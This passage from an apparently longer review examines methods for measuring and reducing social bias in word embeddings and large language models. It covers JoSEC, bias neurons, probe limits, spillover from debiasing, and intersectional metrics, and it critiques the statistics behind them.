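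A more likely cause is the procedure itself. The equalising formula takes the square root of 1 − ‖ν‖², so it requires embeddings of length 1. Newly trained embeddings usually vary in length, and neutralising rescales them to 1. If the researchers did not rescale all the embeddings beforehand, the first round of debiasing used vectors of different lengths and the second used vectors of equal length. The second round would then find a somewhat different subspace and produce a different MAC, regardless of the categories. To test this, someone could remove a random direction first, using the same steps, and then debias for race. If MAC for race was still near 0.892, gender would not be the cause of the loss.

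An experiment by Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, shows how sensitive such scores can be to the equalising step. They used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which contrasts two groups by comparing how closely each is associated with two sets of words. A score of 0 means no difference. In the Google News embeddings, the association of men with mathematics and women with the arts had a score of 0.998. With the original version of hard debiasing, it fell to −1.173, a strong association in the opposite direction. When they neutralised all words and equalised none, it was −0.540.

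Even taken at face value, the drop from 0.925 to 0.892 does not clearly show that any racial bias came back. Debiasing for race was the last step in both cases, so every neutralised word was equally close to all the words in each equalised set. As long as MAC uses these same word lists, neither score reflects any difference between the groups.

The first paper includes one piece of evidence that doesn't rely on MAC. After debiasing for gender alone, the top five analogies for "man" and "woman" paired each occupation with itself, as in "man is to manager as woman is to manager". After debiasing for religion and then gender, one of the five was "man is to chairman as woman is to secretary". The same pair appeared when race was added to the sequence. A second round of debiasing therefore seems to work less well in some respect, though again the result was the same for different sequences.

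### How JoSEC finds its direction

Debiasing one category after another had seemed to work badly, so Cheng and colleagues tried treating all the categories together. In the first paper they stacked the three bias subspaces, with two components each, into a combined subspace and removed the part of each embedding that lay in it. The formula for w_B is correct only if the components are at right angles, so a programmer first has to replace the stacked components with perpendicular ones. Otherwise, with the gender and race directions from the last example, applying the formula to the embedding (1, 0, 0) would subtract (1, 0, 0) for gender and another (0.36, 0.48, 0) for race, leaving (−0.36, −0.48, 0) when the correct result is zero.

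JoSEC removes only one direction. Cheng and colleagues propose that the bias subspace for a combined group lies where the subspaces for its constituent categories intersect, and they look for the direction closest to all of them. Let u be a vector of length 1, and let vᵢ₁ to vᵢₖ be the perpendicular components of category i. The part of u inside that category's subspace has a squared length of (u · vᵢ₁)² + … + (u · vᵢₖ)². By Pythagoras, the squared distance from u to the subspace is 1 minus this amount. Making the total distance as small as possible is therefore the same as maximising:

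sum over all categories i and components j of (u · vᵢⱼ)²

If we stack all the components as the rows of a matrix V, this sum is ‖Vu‖². The vector that maximises it is the first right singular vector of V, which is also the eigenvector of VᵀV with the largest eigenvalue. Software libraries can calculate this vector with a single command.

For example, in three dimensions with axes e₁, e₂ and e₃, suppose the gender subspace is the plane containing e₁ and e₂, and the race subspace is the plane containing e₂ and e₃. For a unit vector u = (x, y, z), the gender plane contributes x² + y² and the race plane y² + z², for a total of x² + 2y² + z². Since x² + y² + z² = 1, the total equals 1 + y². It is largest when y is 1 or −1, so u lies along e₂, the line where the two planes meet.

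The JoSEC paper describes this vector as the first principal component of the stacked vectors. Standard software for principal component analysis subtracts the average first, which would give the wrong vector. For rows e₁, e₂, e₂ and e₃, it would return (1, −2, 1)/√6 instead of e₂. Reversing the sign of one of the two e₂ rows would restore the correct answer, even though the rows would still describe the same planes. The derivation as written requires skipping the subtraction.

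Cheng and colleagues compared JoSEC with debiasing in sequence and with two simpler ways of combining subspaces. SUM adds the corresponding components of the three subspaces, and MEAN divides that sum by three. The table gives MAC for each category and the total.

| Method | Gender | Race | Religion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | 0.598 | 0.870 | 0.900 | 2.368 |
| Original embeddings | 0.623 | 0.892 | 0.859 | 2.374 |
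| MEAN | 0.657 | 0.872 | 0.862 | 2.391 |
| Best sequence (religion, race, gender) | 0.656 | 0.888 | 0.937 | 2.481 |
| JoSEC | 0.703 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 2.534 |

JoSEC has the highest total here, but the stacked subspace from the team's first paper did better on the same corpus. With all three categories it scored 0.794, 0.880 and 0.930, a total of 2.604, although the result for race was not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues did not include it in the comparison, and wrote that they knew of no existing method for jointly debiasing word embeddings. Schlender and Spanakis (2020), in *'Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness'*, had described two methods from other researchers that can handle several categories at once: SoftWEAT and conceptor debiasing, which weakens the bias directions without deleting them entirely. In their test, which covered only religion, conceptor debiasing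 reduced measured bias by an average of 82% in word2vec embeddings, 97% in GloVe and 55% in ConceptNet.

The paper's other test was on combined groups such as Black women. The group words were first names, such as "Aisha" and "Latoya", and the attributes came from lists that Ghavami and Peplau had collected from American students. JoSEC had the highest MAC, beating even hard debiasing that used the names themselves to find the bias subspace. SUM and MEAN did worse than the original embeddings.

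This test probably doesn't measure anything specific to combined groups. Of the 13 attributes for Black women, four ("athletic", "dark-skinned", "loud" and "unintelligent") are also on the list for Black men, so they can't be emergent stereotypes of Black women. The 13 attributes also don't include hair weaves, the paper's opening example of a stereotype that neither race nor gender predicts.

Debiasing the embeddings with JoSEC made almost no difference to the bias of a toxicity classifier that used them. With the original embeddings, the gaps in error rates were 1.27 for gender, 0.64 for race and 0.37 for religion. JoSEC reduced the gender gap by 0.05 but increased the race and religion gaps by 0.02 each, so the total fell by only 0.01. None of the other methods had a substantial effect either. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that bias in embeddings does not reliably correlate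 with bias in applications.

### Linear algebra under a non-linear name

Every step of the JoSEC method is linear algebra, although the paper's title refers to non-linear geometry. The method stacks vectors, finds a singular vector and subtracts a projection. Cheng and colleagues use "non-linear" to mean that sums and averages of the subspaces performed badly, a result that has several simpler explanations.

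One is that a sum of components depends on how the software happens to list them. In the three-dimensional case, suppose the gender plane is always listed as (e₁, e₂). The race plane can be written in many ways, each of which describes exactly the same plane:

| Race components | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| e₂, e₃ | e₁ + e₂ | e₂ + e₃ |
| e₃, e₂ | e₁ + e₃ | 2e₂ |
| e₃, −e₂ | e₁ + e₃ | 0 |

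The last row loses e₂, the only direction that both planes contain. The order of the components depends on which explains more variance, and their signs are arbitrary. JoSEC avoids both problems because it sums the squares of all the products. This makes it a better way to combine subspaces, though still a linear one.

The length of the summed components matters too. SUM is three times MEAN, so the two point in the same directions and should give identical results if their components are rescaled to length 1. They did not, which suggests that the experiment used the vectors without rescaling them. In that case, the formula for w_B subtracts the wrong amount. If the three components in a sum are at right angles, their sum has length √3, and the formula subtracts three times the part of each word that lies along it. This leaves that part reversed and twice as large. With MEAN, the formula subtracts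 only a third of it. It would not be surprising if SUM did more harm than good and MEAN had little effect, but neither result would show how the biases are related.

If each of two categories has only one direction, JoSEC is SUM with the signs aligned and the length corrected. For two vectors of length 1 at an acute angle, the direction closest to both is halfway between them, which is the direction of their sum. If the angle is obtuse, reversing the sign of one vector makes it acute.

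Vargas and Cotterell tested directly whether gender bias in word embeddings is non-linear. They used kernel principal component analysis, which in effect adds new coordinates computed from the old ones, such as squares and products, and looks for a bias subspace in this larger space. A flat subspace there can correspond to a curved surface among the original embeddings. They tried several kinds of curve and found no clear advantage over a linear subspace. For the association of men with careers and women with family in the Google News embeddings, the WEAT score fell from 1.622 to 1.327 with ordinary hard debiasing and to 1.321 with one of the curved versions. They concluded that a linear subspace captures gender bias well, but allowed that some other non-linear method might do better. They tested only gender, so their results don't show how race and gender combine.

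The evidence for an intersection is weak as well. Cheng and colleagues reduced the embeddings to three dimensions, drew the subspaces as planes and observed that they met in a common line. Any two different planes through the origin must meet in a line in three dimensions, but in four or more they usually share only the origin. They also built a reference subspace from the names of combined groups and compared it with the JoSEC direction. JoSEC was closer to it than the gender subspace, the race subspace or random vectors were, but most of the cosines were close to 0. Cheng and colleagues attribute the low values partly to the short lists of names.

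Another problem is that JoSEC looks for intersectional bias where the subspaces of the constituent categories overlap, although the paper defines it as bias that does not overlap with the biases of those categories. Suppose that the first number in an embedding represents gender, the second represents race, and the third represents associations found only with Black women, such as hair weaves. The gender direction is (1, 0, 0) and the race direction is (0, 1, 0). The JoSEC direction is always a mixture of the stacked components, so its third number must be 0. Removing this direction leaves the link with hair weaves unchanged.

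JoSEC finds something much closer to a common factor. If N categories have one direction each and the cosine between any two is r, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (N − 1) × r. The same formula gave the first principal component of several prejudice ratings, with correlations in place of cosines. JoSEC picks out what bias directions have most in common, as that analysis does for attitudes. In the example with two planes, e₂ might represent something like status, which could vary with both gender and race. Reducing it could be useful, but e₁ and e₃, the parts specific to gender and race, would stay in the embeddings, along with anything specific to Black women.

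### What projection leaves behind

All these methods define bias as a word's position along certain directions and then remove those directions. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that this mostly hides the bias. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the Google News embeddings, excluding words gendered by definition, such as "mother", and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 99.9% accuracy before hard debiasing and 92.5% afterwards.

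A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted whether 4,000 others were originally male-biased or female-biased, with 98.25% accuracy before debiasing and 88.88% after. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Removing one direction out of 300 hardly changes the distances between most words, so each word keeps nearly the same neighbours. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the cosine between an occupation and the gender direction averaged about 0.08, ignoring the sign. For two occupations with that value, gender contributes only 0.0064 (0.08 × 0.08) to the cosine between them. Gender contributes more for strongly gendered words, but the other similarities that hold their clusters together are also larger.

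Schröder and colleagues are not convinced that such clusters are evidence of bias. The words might group together for reasons unrelated to gender, for example because they name types of occupation that happen to go with gender stereotypes. The debiasing may also have been incomplete. Results from Vargas and Cotterell give some support to the second explanation. When they removed the gender component from every word, not just those on a list of neutral words, a similar classifier's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 70.2%. That is much lower than 88.88%, though still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

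Why the clusters exist may not matter in practice. Gonen and Goldberg worry about programs such as a CV filter that learns from past hiring decisions to prefer certain words. If female-typed words remain close together, the filter can learn to mark them all down without using a gender direction. Preventing this would require removing the association between gender and occupation from the wider pattern of similarities, which would also remove true information about which occupations resemble each other.

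The criticism applies to categories other than gender. Manzini and colleagues repeated the neighbour test on their own method and found that removing the bias component was not enough to remove the clusters, although using more components helped. This is a particular problem for JoSEC, which removes a single direction for all three categories together.

Cheng and colleagues cite Gonen and Goldberg in both papers, but thought the choice of debiasing method was unlikely to change their findings much. The order effect makes that doubtful, since it may well come from the steps of one particular method. They acknowledge other limits more fully. The first paper used few datasets and tasks, and they note that the way people selected and labelled the comments could have introduced further biases. The second covers only static embeddings, and it tests combined groups only for race and gender because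 there are hardly any suitable word lists for other combinations. In that paper, they describe most bias metrics as indicators at best, and urge practitioners not to rely on the debiased embeddings without also reducing bias in the application itself.

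## Shared representations and spillover in large language models

A large language model recomputes its representation of each word in every new context, layer by layer, so researchers have to study its biases while it is processing text. Some have located the internal parts that make stereotyped answers more likely and counted how many two social categories share. Others have reduced one bias and measured how the rest changed.

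### Neurons that several categories share

A neuron in a language model is a unit that outputs one number, its activation, which later calculations use. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) searched for neurons that contribute to bias in the models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B (B stands for billion parameters). They covered seven categories and used prompts in English, Chinese, German and Filipino.

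Their more successful method uses sentences with a blank, such as "___ are always too sensitive about things", which a model can complete with "women" or "men". The gap between the probabilities of the two words measures how strongly the model prefers the stereotype. The researchers raise one neuron's activation from zero to its usual value, w, in 20 equal steps. At each step they calculate the slope, which is how steeply the gap changes with the activation:

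score = (w / 20) × (sum of the 20 slopes)

Adding up the slopes along a path gives approximately the total change over that path. The score is therefore roughly the gap with the neuron at its usual activation minus the gap with the neuron switched off. If the gap is 0.30 with a neuron and 0.28 without it, the neuron scores about 0.02. Gamboa and colleagues combined the scores from all the prompts and called the 500 highest-scoring neurons "bias neurons". Llama has about 458,000 neurons.

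To check that these neurons matter, they set their activations to zero and gave the models BBQ questions that the text doesn't answer. They scored the results with this formula:

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped choices − 1)

The share includes only answers that name somebody. A model that correctly answers "unknown" 40% of the time, and picks the stereotyped person in 90% of its other answers, scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The researchers also tested the models on general knowledge questions with four options each, so guessing would get about 25% right. The last column shows how much of its accuracy above that level each model lost.

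| Model | Bias score | Fall in bias | Knowledge accuracy | Loss of accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 to 0.07 | 85% | 53.5% to 43.2% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 to 0.47 | 22% | 57.1% to 52.7% | 14% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 to 0.29 | 26% | 41.0% to 39.5% | 9% |

A model that answered BBQ at random would pick the stereotyped person in half of the answers that name somebody, and its bias score would be 0. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lost competence. This is a particular concern for Gemma, whose loss of knowledge was more than half as large as its fall in bias. In Olmo the fall in bias was nearly three times the loss of knowledge, so those neurons seem to have some specific connection to stereotyped answers. A rival method, which selected neurons active mainly on biased text, reduced the bias scores by only 1 to 20%.

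Gamboa and colleagues then found the top 500 neurons for each category separately and counted how many each pair of categories had in common. The overlap ranged from 11.4% to 80.8% across pairs and averaged 29% in Llama, 42% in Olmo and 52% in Gemma. Two random sets of 500 neurons in Llama would share about 0.1%.

However, random sets are too weak a baseline. All the prompts ask for one word to fill a blank, so neurons that help with this task in general could appear on every list. A better comparison would use harmless contrasts in the same format, such as "cats" and "dogs".

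The neurons for two languages overlapped by only 6.6 to 30.6%, which suggests that wording and format matter a great deal. The lowest figures may partly reflect the Filipino prompts, which covered only gender and sexual orientation. But English and Chinese, whose prompts covered all seven categories, still shared only 16.8 to 30.6%, depending on the model. In Gemma, English and Chinese bias shared 20.4% of their neurons, while age bias and disability bias shared 43.2%. If the neurons represented prejudice independently of the words used, we would expect sexism in English and sexism in Chinese to share more of them.

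Gamboa and colleagues suggest that gender, nationality and class are central to how models represent bias, because these categories overlapped most with others. But no category ranked in the top three for average overlap in all three models. Gender was third in Llama and last in Gemma, while religion was first in Olmo and second to last in Llama.

Most of Llama's bias neurons are in its last two layers, shortly before the model chooses a word, although those for disability are more common in early layers. In *BIASEDIT*, by contrast, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that early layers contributed most to gender and racial bias in an older model, GPT-2 Medium. They disrupted the word that names a group, then restored one internal state at a time to see which one brought the bias back. The two results are compatible if a model retrieves associations with a group in early layers and uses them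 to choose a word in late layers. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the position just before the stereotyped word mattered more in the later layers.

Gamboa and colleagues also compared eight versions of Olmo from successive stages of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The distribution of bias neurons across layers barely changed, so they conclude that the model learned this pattern mostly from its original training text. However, the neurons' effect on the model's answers can grow or shrink even if they stay in the same layers.

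### Why a probe can be perfect or nearly useless

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers, for example to predict whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. If a probe succeeds, the numbers contain that information. The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random sentence about one group higher than a random sentence about the other. The AUC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

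Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, probed BERT, Qwen 2.5 7B and four versions of GPT-2 for gender, race, religion and age. With pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the AUC was 1.000 for every model and category. It fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 when only 30% of 300 sentences mentioned a group.

The perfect scores are not surprising, because the sentences in a pair differ only in a word that names a group, and any good language model would represent that word. A model without any stereotypes could therefore score 1.000. Hai and Li acknowledge that a successful probe is evidence about representations, not harm.

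To see why the AUC falls on ordinary text, suppose that a share α of the sentences mentions a group. The rest are neutral, and their labels are random. Hai and Li prove that, under their assumptions, the best possible AUC is:

AUC = α² × Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) × Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Here s is the distance between the two groups of marked sentences, measured in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. The three terms correspond to drawing two marked sentences, one marked and one neutral, or two neutral ones. In the experiments s was between 8 and 40, so both values of Φ are practically 1 and the formula becomes:

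AUC = 1 − (1 − α)²/2

A perfect probe errs only when both sentences are neutral, and then only half the time. If 30% of sentences are marked, its maximum accuracy is 1 − 0.49/2 = 0.755. Real probes scored slightly lower because they had few examples to learn from. More complex classifiers didn't solve the problem and usually did worse than the simple one.

An auditor who gets an AUC near 0.5 may conclude that a model doesn't represent a category, when in fact the test was too small or too few of the sentences mentioned a group. The table shows how common such sentences must be for a perfect probe to give a statistically significant result. It assumes two equally common labels and a 5% false-positive rate.

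| Test sentences | Marked share for a 50% chance of detection | Marked share for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16% |
| 300 | 6% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 5% |

In Hai and Li's simulations, probes that had to learn from data needed 2 to 2.5 times as many marked sentences as a perfect probe. Combined groups require more sentences still, because they appear less often in texts. For an 80% chance of detection, an auditor needs 64 sentences if 20% of them mention one of the groups under study, but about 5,300 if only 2% do.

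One of their experiments comes closer to measuring stereotypes. They trained a gender probe on marked sentences and applied it to sentences about the occupations of people whose gender was not stated. The probe separated male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, highest in Qwen. The models therefore represent a nurse as closer to women even when the sentence gives no gender. The test covered only 16 occupations, and such an association can also reflect accurate knowledge about who does which job.

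Similar transfers could show whether categories share a direction, for example by testing whether a probe trained on gender also separates racial groups. Hai and Li's main results cannot show this because each category had its own probe, and two probes can both be perfectly accurate whether their directions are identical or at right angles.

### Reducing one bias and measuring four

In 2025, Chand and colleagues applied four debiasing techniques to ten models with one to seven billion parameters. Logit steering subtracts a bias direction from the model's activations in the second-to-last layer, and activation patching does the same in the last five layers. Prompt debiasing puts an instruction such as "Treat all genders equally" before the text. BiasEdit, which Xu and colleagues had developed, changes some of the model's parameters.

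The targets were gender, race, religion and profession. Besides the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, each StereoSet item has an unrelated one, such as "Dogs have funny tails". The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of items on which the model gives the unrelated sentence a lower probability than at least one of the others. The researchers combine it with the stereotype score (SS) into a single score, ICAT:

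ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 65 gets 90 × 35/50 = 63. Chand and colleagues write that a model guessing at random would get 50, but under their definition it would get 67. An unrelated sentence comes first in only a third of random rankings, so the LMS is 67, and the SS is 50. A model that produced gibberish could therefore score higher than a coherent model with moderate stereotypes. General damage lowers the LMS but moves the SS towards 50, so the combined score can rise or fall.

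The average effects were mostly bad, even for the targeted category. Targeting profession lowered the profession ICAT score by 3.16 points. Targeting race lowered the profession score more (3.20 points) than the race score (1.70 points).

Individual results varied widely around these averages. The 40 results behind the 3.16-point fall had a standard deviation of about 9 points, calculated from the test statistics that Chand and colleagues report. If those results were roughly normally distributed, more than a third of them were improvements. The evidence for the two falls of about 3 points is also modest, with p-values near 0.03 in a matrix of 16 averages.

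The techniques also often failed to reduce the bias they targeted. BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of runs, but prompt debiasing did so in only 45%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%. Random changes to a model would lower the score about half the time. If a technique has no reliable effect on gender bias, its effect on religious bias can't show how the two biases are related.

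The failures may have occurred because Chand and colleagues calculated each bias direction from the model's last layer but subtracted it in earlier layers, where the same direction may represent something else.

Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations from debiasing aimed at other categories, followed by gender. Chand and colleagues think that models may represent religion in a way that is closely entangled with race and gender. They also mention a simpler explanation, the small number of test items. If debiasing randomly reverses a tenth of the model's choices in each category, the stereotype score typically shifts by the following amounts:

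| Category | Items | Typical random shift |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 78 | 3.6 points |
| Gender | 242 | 2.0 points |
| Profession | 827 | 1.1 points |
| Race | 976 | 1.0 point |

Chance alone would therefore put religion first and gender second, for both good and bad changes. But chance can't explain why 31.5% of all checks on untargeted categories showed a significant worsening, since a sound test would produce one by chance in only about 2.5% of checks. Debiasing affected untargeted categories, either because the model represents them together with the targeted ones or because the intervention disturbed the model as a whole.

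### How much is general damage?

BiasEdit can be used to estimate the damage a strong intervention does. It trains small networks to calculate changes to a model's parameters. One training objective makes stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equally probable, and the other keeps the probability of meaningless sentences constant to protect the model's general ability. Xu and colleagues trained it on gender, race and religion together, so their results don't measure spillover.

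In Llama 3 8B, the stereotype score for gender fell from 72.3 to 49.2, close to the ideal of 50. The language modelling score fell from 95.8 to 82.4. Xu and colleagues compare the meaningless sentence with each of the other two separately, so guessing gives a language modelling score of 50 in their version.

If the editing made the model guess on some items and left the others unchanged, the model would have to guess on 29% of the items to lose 13.4 of its 45.8 points above chance. This would also remove 29% of its 22.3-point excess preference for stereotypes, lowering the stereotype score by 6.5 points, or 28% of the actual 23.1-point fall. The same calculation gives 36% for race and 27% for religion. On this rough estimate, most of the reduction in bias was genuine, but a substantial part came from damage to the model.

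Xu and colleagues' results for the other techniques they tested also suggest that it is hard to reduce bias strongly without damaging the model. In Llama, methods that subtract a bias direction barely affected coherence, but they left the gender score at about 68. In Gemma 2B, one of these methods reduced the gender score from 69.3 to 52.2 but also lowered the language modelling score by 12.5 points. There was at least one exception in Mistral 7B, where BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score for religion from 56.1 to 50.4 with almost no loss, though Mistral had little religious bias to begin with.

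Subtracting a gender direction may change a model's religion score because the model represents gender and religion together, or because the subtraction damages the model more generally. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by also subtracting a direction unrelated to social groups, such as the one from "cat" to "dog", at a strength that reduces coherence as much as the gender direction did. If the religion score changed equally in both cases, the change would not be evidence of a shared representation.

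### Training against gender bias

Paraschou and colleagues used a gentler method, direct preference optimisation. Each training example pairs a question with a preferred and a rejected answer, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. They made two examples from each of 3,847 BBQ questions about gender, one for each wrong answer. They then tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on other gender questions and the remaining BBQ categories.

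Across all questions combined, accuracy rose for every category in all three models. The table shows the change in percentage points on ambiguous questions alone, where the only correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information.

| Category | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 |
| Transgender identity | +4.4 | +3.9 | +0.7 |
| Age | +1.9 | +6.4 | +8.4 |
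| Disability | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
| Nationality | +4.2 | +3.3 | +3.1 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |
| Race | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
| Religion | +0.9 | +2.4 | +2.8 |
| Socioeconomic status | +0.9 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | −5.6 | −0.2 |
| Average without gender | +1.1 | +0.3 | +2.1 |

Two of the published figures for Qwen, on transgender identity and sexual orientation, contradict the totals for those categories, so the table uses the values that the totals imply. Paraschou and colleagues report larger average gains of 2.8, 3.7 and 2.9 points, but these averages include gender twice, once for the training questions. Llama's average across the other categories hardly changed, because large gains on race and age offset large losses on physical appearance and sexual orientation.

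The models may have done worse on physical appearance questions without an answer in the text because they became more willing to name somebody, rather than more prejudiced. That would also fit their results when the text did contain the answer, where accuracy on physical appearance rose by 25.1, 20.3 and 8.8 points. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the person they wrongly named was the stereotyped one. For Mistral, a change in format exaggerates the fall. Before training, it often failed to reply with a single letter, and the researchers left those replies out. If we count them as errors, the fall is 7.6 points instead of 11.0.

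Greater willingness to answer can't fully explain the result, since accuracy on ambiguous questions about race and nationality rose in all three models. It is unclear why physical appearance differs.

The improvements are also hard to interpret. Every ambiguous BBQ question has the same kind of correct answer, so a model that learns from gender questions to say "not answerable" when the text gives no evidence can apply this rule to religion questions too. That would be useful in practice but would not show that the model has a common representation of sexism and religious prejudice. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate what the models learned about bias from what they learned about the format.

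### Do biased models have several biases?

The scores that these researchers measured before debiasing allow a first look at whether biases correlate across models. Xu and colleagues report the following stereotype scores:

| Model | Parameters | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.36 billion | 65.6 | 61.6 | 62.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | 69.3 | 64.2 | 62.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 70.2 | 65.0 | 56.1 |
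| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 72.3 | 65.0 | 60.9 |

Gender and racial bias correlate at 0.95 across the four models. Religious bias correlates negatively with both, at −0.42 with gender bias and −0.58 with racial bias. Four models are far too few for firm conclusions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.95 correlation runs from about −0.14 to 1.00. Gender and racial bias also both increase with model size, so size alone could account for the correlation.

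The BBQ results suggest that a common factor can also arise from a model's general tendency to name somebody, much as one can arise in a questionnaire from respondents' tendency to agree with statements. Before training, Llama had the lowest accuracy of Paraschou and colleagues' three models on ambiguous questions in every category, which resembles generalised prejudice. But when the text did contain the answer, Mistral had the lowest accuracy in every category, and Llama did better than Qwen in most of them. Llama was apparently more likely to name somebody, and Mistral less likely.

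To control for this response style, researchers could compare how often each model picks the stereotyped person when it names anyone. This needs only the models' answers, so it could include commercial models whose parameters are secret.

### From hostility to one group to hostility to others

An experiment can give stronger evidence of spillover than a correlation by making a model's answers about one group more hostile and measuring whether its answers about other groups change. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Out, Bias In*, found that an intervention based on stigmas unrelated to race made a model's answers about race more stigmatising. But it also changed answers to questions without the racial descriptions, so they don't interpret the result as specific to racial stigma. The intervention may have made the model more likely to give a certain kind of answer, whatever the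 question was about.

Research on human prejudice suggests how to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose researchers gave a model the persona of someone hostile to immigrants, or trained it on a narrow set of hostile statements about them. If the model had learned which prejudices go together in people, its ratings of gay people and Muslims should fall, while its ratings of conservative Christians and rich people should stay the same or perhaps rise. If it had merely become more negative, its ratings of all these groups should fall, along with its ratings of dentists and left-handed people. If it had only shifted towards one answer option, the apparent change in attitude should disappear when the researchers reverse the wording of the questions.

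When a model is prompted to play a persona, its answers may only reflect what it has learned about human prejudice. Transfer after narrow training, with no persona in the prompt, would be better evidence that the model's default answers have changed.

### Small models and large ones

The largest model in these experiments has eight billion parameters. Researchers used models with public parameters because they can't inspect or edit the neurons of a closed commercial system. Chand and colleagues found that the smaller models in their sample generally lost more coherence after debiasing. They think small models use the same internal representations for more functions, so any change disturbs several functions at once.

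If that is right, spillover from general damage should shrink as models grow, though spillover from associations in the training text might not. A larger model could represent religion and ethnicity more separately, but it could also learn more of the real connections between them, for example that many Muslims in Europe have a migration background. An intervention that weakened the association between Muslims and immigrants would then affect both categories even if it did not damage the model.

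## How language models judge combined identities

To test a model for an interaction, researchers can ask it about all four combinations of two groups and compare the results with the sum of the two groups' separate effects. Most early studies tested only whether the combined group fared worst. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, examined BERT, GPT-2 and other models that compute a word's embedding from its context. They used first names typical of white men as the reference and tested how other groups' names differed in their associations with, for example, pleasant and unpleasant words. They concluded that bias against Black women exceeded the bias against either constituent group, and that race contributed more to that bias than gender did.

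The summary figures are less clear. In one version of BERT, 71% of the tests on combined groups showed a significant stereotypical bias, compared with 58% for race and 32% for gender. In the larger of two versions of GPT-2, the shares were 10% for combined groups, 42% for race and 15% for gender. Only one of the seven models showed such bias most often in the tests on combined groups.

The score they used also makes sums hard to check. It divides the difference between two groups' associations by the standard deviation of all the names in both groups, which grows as the groups move apart. If the names within each group have a standard deviation of 1, a difference of D between two equally large groups gives:

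score = D / √(1 + D²/4)

A difference of 1 gives a score of 0.89, and a difference of 2 gives 1.41. If race and gender each shifted the association by 1, and the shift for Black women's names were exactly the sum of the two, their score would be 1.41, well below 0.89 + 0.89.

Other researchers looked at the content of the associations. According to *Unequal Representations* (2020), in GloVe and BERT embeddings "female" is implicitly white and "Black" is implicitly masculine. In 2021 Guo and Caliskan searched contextual embeddings for emergent associations with combined groups. Researchers then turned to generated text. *Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective* (Yanaka, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kirk and colleagues (2021) examined which occupations a model suggested for people with combined identities, and that Ma and colleagues (2023)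 asked models about the characteristics of 106 combined groups.

### Why "worse than each part" is not enough

Rahul and colleagues point out that many audits of language models still call a combination of identities intersectional if the model's answers about it lie further from some reference than its answers about either part. In their example, a model rates the anxiety and depression of described people, with a Hindu man as the reference. Its anxiety rating is 3 points higher if the person is a woman, and its depression rating is 4 points higher if the person is Muslim. If these effects add up, the ratings for a Muslim woman are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference. That is more than 3 or 4, so the audits would call the combination intersectional even though the two effects don't interact.

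The rule can also miss a real interaction. The table adds a 1.5-point interaction in different directions. In the last row, being Muslim lowers anxiety by 4 points instead of raising depression.

| Effect of being Muslim | Interaction | Muslim woman's distance | Distance beyond the larger part |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 depression | None | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| +4 depression | 1.5, in the direction of the sum | 6.5 | +2.5 |
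| +4 depression | 1.5, at a right angle to the sum | 5.2 | +1.2 |
| −4 anxiety | 1.5, on depression | 1.8 | −2.2 |

In the last row the two effects on anxiety nearly cancel, which leaves the Muslim woman close to the reference despite the interaction.

Let u be the larger of the two shifts and v the smaller. If they add up exactly, the squared distance of the combination exceeds that of u by:

‖u + v‖² − ‖u‖² = ‖v‖² + 2 (u · v)

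This is positive unless v points strongly against u. Two shifts of equal length count as an interaction under the rule whenever the angle between them is less than 120 degrees. When a model rates people on many traits, two unrelated shifts are usually roughly at right angles, so most combinations satisfy the rule by default. Rahul and colleagues used one model's real answers to build a dataset with no interactions, and 75.5% of combinations still lay further from the average than either part did. In the real answers of the models they audited, the share was 75 to 83%.

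### Measuring the distance from the sum

Their alternative starts with an ordinary regression. Each described person, or persona, has six attributes, and the regression gives every value of every attribute its own effect:

predicted answers = constant + gender + age + orientation + class + religion + caste

The residual is what the regression can't explain. If two identities interact, people who have both tend to have residuals in the same direction. The researchers average these residuals across all nine traits or all the questions, and the length of the resulting vector is the additive residual distance. Interactions of the same size give the same distance, whatever their direction.

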